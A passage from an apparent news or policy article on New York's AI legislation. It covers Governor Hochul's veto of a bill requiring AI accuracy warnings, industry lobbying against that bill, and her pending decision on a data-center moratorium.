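The 2025 votes suggest that passing it may be easier than getting it signed. In November Hochul vetoed a bill, passed almost unanimously by the legislature, that would have made AI platforms warn users on screen that answers might be inaccurate, as ChatGPT and some others already do. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, as did Netflix, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Hochul called it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that could run into constitutional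 problems, since it also covered fiction and art. Its Assembly sponsor, Clyde Vanel, believed he had already worked out flexible wording with the industry, much as Bores had believed in 2025, and hoped to compromise with the governor's office next year.

Signing a bill that lets the state restrict a company's computing would be a much bigger step for her than requiring a warning label. But she has been willing to confront the industry over data centers. In July she ordered a one-year moratorium on new large ones and then campaigned on it, while polls showed that voters were deeply skeptical of them. The legislature has passed a stricter moratorium, which technology companies strongly oppose, and she has until the end of December to sign or veto it.
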